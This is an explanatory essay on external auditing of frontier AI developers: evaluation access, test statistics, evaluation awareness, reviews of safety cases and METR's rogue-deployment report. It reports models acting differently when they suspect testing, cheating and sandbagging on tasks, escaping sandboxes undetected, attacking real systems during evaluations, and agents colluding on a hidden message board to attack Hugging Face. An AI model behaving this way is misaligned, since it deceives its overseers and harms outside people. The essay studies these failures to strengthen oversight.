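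Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. If a developer hands over thousands of pages at the start of such a week, the auditor can use very little of the material.

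### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 dangerous biology requests to the product and it refuses every one. The record looks perfect, but the auditor may have been lucky. If each request independently has a probability p of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

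(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If users send the product a million such requests a day, that result is still consistent with 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these trials. The auditor would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

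Even these figures assume that the requests are independent and that the marking catches every dangerous answer. If the 3,000 requests are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings of a question alike, the auditor has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 1 in 10. If the person or program marking the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound for 3,000 independent trials doubles to 1 in 500.

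The test requests must also resemble the ones that the product will receive. An attacker keeps trying requests until one works and then reuses it, rather than drawing at random from the auditor's list. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how the evaluators choose their questions. Gradients and fine-tuning help because they let auditors search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. A search that finds no failures does not give a simple bound like 3/n, but it may be better evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

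### When the model can tell that it is being tested

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model fails as often in real use as under test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 conversations it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in all 3,000 trials, the auditor will see no failures and report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is ten times that. Running 30,000 trials would make the error worse, because the reported bound would fall to 1 in 10,000 while the true rate stayed the same.

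Models now often recognise that they may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. If the model behaved normally only in the other 4% of runs, 120 of 3,000 trials would be informative, and the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would.

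Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an auditor who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that line.

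*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It examined how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on what it thinks the examiner wants than on whether it knows it is being tested.

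A model that believes it is in a test may also behave more recklessly. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

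Auditors cannot correct for all this by adding a fixed safety margin, because the effect varies in size and direction. They need to measure it for each model, which takes more than queries. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how those choices changed the results. An outside auditor with access to the same internals could investigate this. Auditors could also compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, if the company let them analyse records of its customers' conversations, which are among the most sensitive it holds.

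### Sharing secrets with auditors

Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors the deep access they need. A company can bring the auditors inside its existing protections, using contracts, locked rooms and monitored computers. It can also use newer technology that lets auditors analyse material without being able to read or copy all of it.

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to read sensitive material on site. A biosecurity specialist could read the model's most dangerous answers on a monitored company computer at the developer's office and leave with only an agreed set of notes. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar when they put sensitive files in a "clean room", a physically or digitally isolated space, and let only a "clean team" see them. Its members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

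The lead auditor can also split the audit team. One specialist reads the dangerous biology answers, another examines how the company protects its weights, and neither sees the other's material, so no one person can leak everything. But the lead auditor then has to rely on conclusions whose evidence they may not have read. The team could also miss a problem that involves both areas, such as a security flaw that exposes the biology transcripts.

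Confidentiality agreements set out what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and the liability for breaches. Professional bodies could also sanction auditors who mishandle secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend controls such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. Disputes are likely, because a company can call almost anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle them quickly, so that a company cannot stall an audit by arguing about its scope.

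Technical controls can reduce the need to trust auditors with a developer's secrets. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and auditors send in the analyses they want to run. They can fine-tune the model or study its activations but cannot copy it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes sandboxes and encrypted interfaces for such work.

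Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, can protect both sides. The auditor can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the auditor's questions. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and AISI had tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

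Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. A model could read every internal message about a release and report whether anyone had objected, without showing the auditor the messages. But the auditor would not know what the model had missed.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company relied on an AI agent for its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about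 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. An auditor who relies on AI summaries should at least read a random sample of the originals, chosen independently of the company.

### Theft, leaks, cost and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about security. An auditor who can fine-tune a model and test its filters learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge would be valuable to a criminal. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Full access to activations and gradients increases the risk that someone could reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. Auditors who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

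Charnock and colleagues reply that developers could probably contain these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, restricting what each auditor can see and using the legal protections above. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. I find this convincing enough in principle for documents and interviews, because the arrangements are old and the material resembles what other industries share. I find it less convincing for full access to a model's internals, because the best tools for protecting both sides have had little testing at scale.

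The evaluators' own security also matters. In the July incident, AISI ran Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The four incidents in Anthropic's own records came from tests that one outside partner had built. In those tests, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them.

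These cases support strict conditions on testing more than they support refusing access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By October it could resume most of its work. Smaller evaluators without a government's resources might struggle to do the same, so higher security standards could leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from.

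Some companies have argued that auditors don't need deep access. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI legislation, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for source code alone, since a language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, but it is not a reason to stop auditors from fine-tuning the model or examining its activations.

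Audits also take up developers' staff time. Employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and those who know how may be busy with the next release. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would help. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits may outweigh the burden, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But most of those assessments have been short and shallow, so they are weak evidence that the benefits of deeper access would outweigh its burden.

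A four-week evaluation can delay a launch, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, leaving the auditors to test a version nobody will use. Auditors could begin with an earlier checkpoint and save the last few days for confirming their main results on the final version. Developers can also share output probabilities, which give more precise estimates from fewer samples. Neither measure gives auditors time to develop a test for a danger they discover halfway through.

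The published case for deeper access comes largely from an overlapping group of researchers. Stephen Casper, for example, helped write the 2024 paper, the 2026 paper on external access and the frontier auditing proposal. Experiments on open models provide good support for the group's technical claims about what each kind of access allows, but its confidence that developers can manage the risks rests more on comparisons with other industries.

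### The access outside evaluators get today

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators' black-box access usually lasted days instead of weeks, and sometimes included the chain of thought. The evaluators often received little technical information and could not verify much of it. No developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. The survey relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements.

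Government institutes have generally seen more than private evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of how the filters worked and where they were weak. For its December results on Mythos 5.2, AISI tested a version that Anthropic had not yet released, with its safeguards off. Private evaluators have also seen some internal records, such as the transcripts that Anthropic gathered for METR.

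Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer evaluators more already: fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses, a detailed account of their own test methods and at least 20 business days. For now, developers largely decide what each evaluator sees, and the public may not even learn whose model was tested. In AISI's December sandbox tests, for example, the newest model escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, but the institute identified it only by the code name DERWENT.

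## Reviewing a developer's written case for safety

Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims by reading its risk report or safety case and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can criticise the argument without building one of their own. By contrast, METR assembled the assessment of four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* itself.

### Taking the argument apart

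The reviewer starts by writing down the argument's conclusion and each claim that supports it. Some developers do much of this themselves. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that Anthropic's models very probably have no severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, about its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and its tests of them.

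The reviewer then marks the claims that the conclusion depends on. In the biology example, three claims must all be true: one about the filters, one about ways around them, and one about the security of the weights. If the reviewer thinks each is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%.

A safety case is stronger when it has a backup. Suppose a product is safe if either the model lacks a dangerous ability or the filters work. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that both are false is only 1%. But if the developer supports both claims with tests that the model can recognise, a single mistake could undermine both. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes a similar dependence, since many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1, that its models are unlikely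 to have strong covert abilities, were false. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with Claim 1.

Next, the reviewer asks for the evidence that these claims lack. A question is useful if its answer could change the reviewer's mind. Examples include how many dangerous requests the filters missed and whether the tested version is the one on sale. The reviewer should also ask the developer to confirm the argument's unstated assumptions.

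The reviewer then looks for ways each claim could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. To find them, the reviewer can search for a counter-example or ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked that question about each body of evidence they reviewed.

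Suppose a harmless model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that recognises the test passes it 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous sees it pass. The new probability is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

so the pass was hardly worth having. If a dangerous model passed only 5% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.6%. In practice reviewers have to guess these rates. Barrett and colleagues found that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

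Finally, the reviewer states where they agree and disagree. METR gives each major claim three ratings, for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information, and METR's own agreement with the claim. Separate ratings are useful because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. METR also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, and reserves "critical" for problems serious enough to change the main conclusion.

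### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successor's training data or planting flaws in the company's code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the same danger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

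| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public material | Full report, draft internal critique, sample test data, checklist answers, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal critique, some monitoring results, material from the March review |
| Redactions in Anthropic's report | Short technical passages, which METR found justified | Five passages, which METR found mostly reasonable | None that Anthropic asked METR to judge |
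| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Effect of revisions | From 6 significant and 17 minor objections to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor objections dropped | 1 significant and 1 minor objection dropped |

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

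The most useful discovery came when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning misbehaviour without stopping it, so an innocent chain of thought would be weaker evidence that the model was behaving well. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake, but a reader of the public report could not have caught it.

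The discovery also strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but behaving well when a situation looks like a test may be a simple habit that needs no written reasoning. A model with that habit could pass Anthropic's tests for bad goals. METR also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR still judged the risk low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

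METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it relied on them when judging the model's abilities.

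### Two looks at Claude Opus 4.6

In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections. One was that Anthropic had looked for harmful goals largely with artificial scenarios that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise. METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison was loose because the set-up and the method of detecting cheats had changed. This and other misbehaviour made METR suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed more. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

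The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed improved tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

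Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the published result probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but the disclosure also slightly raised its concern that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

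Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the first. It resolved, for instance, METR's complaint that the company had considered only reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of dangerous goals, when other stages of training could produce them too. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. METR remained uncertain whether the model could hide such goals, and both of its major objections stood. Anthropic had enough time between the reports to explain its argument better, but probably not to run the experiments that would have answered METR.

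For the May review, METR saw the wording of the staff survey, and it was worse than it had looked. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model could do so. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the dangerous level, and it put the key question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

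METR also learned that one of the five employees Anthropic had followed up with had never directly answered the question. In March, METR had accepted that all five had changed their answers. The correct count was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who had not said.

The reasoning also had a gap. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by doing all the programming and experiments while people chose the direction.

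METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests had shown the model's limits, and because after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a relevant field. In its updated review, METR anticipated that Anthropic would correct the survey count, but still considered the evidence inadequate.

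None of METR's three reviews contains a critical objection, but the grades don't show how close the May review came to a rejection. Anthropic's own case failed, but METR had outside evidence for the conclusion, so even serious faults in Anthropic's argument could not change it. METR says it might otherwise have called some of those faults critical.

### When there is no record of public use

The March review relied on outside evidence too. METR (2026) would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new feats. A reviewer working before release has no such record, so with the same documents they would have to ask for more evidence or accept a weaker conclusion, and either could be awkward for a company with a launch date.

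Weeks of uneventful public use are fairly good support for METR's conclusion in May, because if a model could automate a field of research, some of its many users would probably notice and say so. They are much weaker support for the conclusion in March, because a model that slipped a flaw into its developer's code, or bad examples into its successor's training data, might cause no visible incident for months. It could also do this on the company's own computers before the public had access to it.

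Developers could partly replace the missing record with closely monitored internal use, or with a limited release and a fixed date for revisiting the review. The monitoring would have to be thorough, because if a company checks a random tenth of a model's work, even a perfect monitor will miss a single act of sabotage nine times out of ten. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%.

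OpenAI got outside criticism before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. The timing was especially important because a company cannot recall weights once people have copied them. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model until it reached the "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, so its staff fine-tuned it as an attacker would. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work, which would have taken considerable resources.

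METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and could question the researchers (METR, 2025). OpenAI asked only for suggestions on bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only ones it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones. METR considered the remaining urgent one partly addressed.

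Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a later model's classification might well depend on that test. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and reran it on all the models. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data for its simulated attacker, to make the training more like the test.

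OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". It replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after robust fine-tuning. METR had improved the measurements behind that conclusion but could not check whether the group had applied its threshold correctly.

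### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on tests of both showed it lacked at least one.

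Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with almost no help from Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. The method aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone, so that they would not all settle on the same objections. The team then made its own list of routes to severe harm and compared it with the company's reasoning. Two members went through the logic line by line, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original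 case fails.

Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the wording. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The paper also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which would greatly change how much damage a bad model could do.

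The reviewers disputed the first premise with counter-examples in which severe harm required no stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

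The CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were also accidents. A model trying to cause such a failure would have to get its change approved without revealing the change's purpose, but that may take far less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of. The counter-examples leave the first premise without adequate support, though they don't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

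On the second premise, the team found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The stealth tests were also not fully independent of one another, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. And since developers want a model to understand its circumstances, the company would be working to build some of the abilities that its safety case depended on the model not having.

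The other two counter-cases were about more than the tests. One was that human overseers get tired, trust machines too readily and can't read everything a fast model produces. The other was that testing a product is never enough in industries such as aviation, where companies must also show that their procedures and organisation are sound.

The review has its own limits, and for some of the six reviewers it was their first work on safety cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter the bias of a case's authors but can exaggerate faults. They also held the paper to the standard for a real deployment decision without knowing whether Google had used it for one. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and praise the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for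 releasing a model.

### What access added

Reviewers without access did well at finding faults in reasoning. They didn't need Google's records to notice an undefined term or to think of CrowdStrike. Using only the public text, thezvi objected to Anthropic's claim in August that it would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. If such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it, so its other protections may well have failed too. Careful readers could also have caught part of the problem with the staff survey, because Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in another public document.

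The reviewers did much worse with claims about what happened inside the company. thezvi could not easily evaluate Anthropic's claims about its training as an outsider, and had to assume the company was not leaving out the worst. METR needed Anthropic's answers to learn about the pressure on the chain of thought, the flawed experiment and the employee who had never answered. Anthropic itself supplied the damaging fact in each case, so these reviews are good evidence that giving reviewers access exposes honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would expose a lie.

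Access also saves reviewers work. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing material that Google DeepMind may already have had, such as a list of the ways the model could cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much reviewers' access can vary within a few weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's.

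In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was more pointed than any in the three earlier reviews. METR's access may not fully explain the difference, because the models had also become more capable since then.

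The public can check little of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly unsure how to combine it.

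## Checking safeguards, comparing companies and investigating incidents

The reviewers of risk reports had to start from the developer's own argument. Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it, compare several developers' answers to the same question, or reconstruct what happened in an incident. They gather much more of the evidence themselves in this work, although so far they have usually needed the developer's permission.

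### Turning "the filter works" into a test

Suppose the developer in the biology example claims that its filter stops people from using the model to make biological weapons. Nobody can test the claim in that form. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. Cotra was writing about the danger of people losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Claims about filters are easier to make testable, because a tester can imitate the person the filter is supposed to stop.

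The tester and the developer first have to agree on what counts as a failure. A complete and correct answer to one of 100 laboratory questions that specialists consider dangerous should count, but a textbook account of how viruses replicate should not. They also have to describe the attacker, since a filter that stops a hobbyist working for an afternoon may not stop a team of experts working for two months. A usable requirement might be that a skilled team with no inside knowledge, working for four weeks on the version that customers use, gets complete and correct answers to at most two of the 100 questions.

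The developer might prefer to promise that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but such a filter alone offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance that an attempt from that account succeeds falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Testers should therefore examine the filter, the monitoring and the bans together, and check whether a banned user can easily come back.

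The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a filter that blocked every question about biology would pass any test of whether it prevents misuse. Suppose that 10 of every million requests are dangerous, and the filter catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff reviewing the alerts would see about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. The developer would be tempted to loosen the filter, and the test result would then no longer apply to the product in use.

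### Who tests, and what happens to the flaws they find

The British and American government institutes do some of this testing, and developers also bring in private specialists. In October Anthropic said it was working with METR, the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July.

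Testers who find a flaw generally report it privately, as researchers in software security do. They give the developer enough detail to reproduce the failure, the developer changes the safeguard, and the testers try again. The second attempt should include close variants of the first attack, because a developer can easily block one phrasing without fixing the weakness. Any public account comes later and in general terms. Readers may learn that testers found problems and that the developer fixed them, but they usually cannot judge how serious the problems were. The details may also have to stay secret longer than they would for ordinary software, because the same weakness could affect other companies' models.

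In 2026, outside researchers with weeks of deep access at Anthropic and OpenAI found gaps in how the companies monitored their own AI agents, as METR and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported.

A pass can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the filter. Attackers learn from one another, so a team that failed in March might succeed in September using methods discovered since. The model behind the filter also improves. Suppose the filter lets through answers to two of the 100 questions, and the old model's answers are correct 10% of the time. On average, 0.2 correct answers leak. If a new model is correct 80% of the time, the same filter leaks an average of 1.6 correct answers, eight times as many. A pass should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a new model or the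 discovery of a new kind of attack.

### One question for four companies

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment". AI agents are systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

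Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR then divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

| | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, the companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
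| Motive | Real incidents, including some that companies reported privately; cheating in METR's own tests; information about training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity | Details of the models' design, statements from the companies, tests of monitoring | The models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring had caught many real cases, but its quality varied. |

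METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The evidence about motive is better because METR looked mainly at what agents had done during real work and difficult tests. It gave little weight to staged scenarios, which models increasingly recognise. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary that argues for compulsory outside evaluation, METR collected 44 incidents and found cheating in 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks. The cheating rate also affects the evidence about means. If an agent appears to succeed at half of a set of tasks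 but 16% of those successes are cheats, its real success rate is 42%.

But METR could collect only incidents that somebody had noticed, so the lack of known attempts to gain power is weaker evidence than it looks. The conclusion about monitoring also relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. A company can get such a statement wrong in good faith, as Anthropic did in the pilot review with its first answer about pressure on the chain of thought.

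METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers may therefore be unable to check some of METR's conclusions, because a company can withhold the evidence for them.

METR's main conclusions are about the four companies as a group, so they give customers little help in comparing one company with another. In its progress report, METR described the monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without identifying the weaker ones. Regulators may find the exercise more useful, because it covers models that companies use internally and may never release. METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for the risks these models pose than assessing one model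 at its launch. This seems right, since a model can misbehave on a company's own computers long before any launch.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model must break into software using a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

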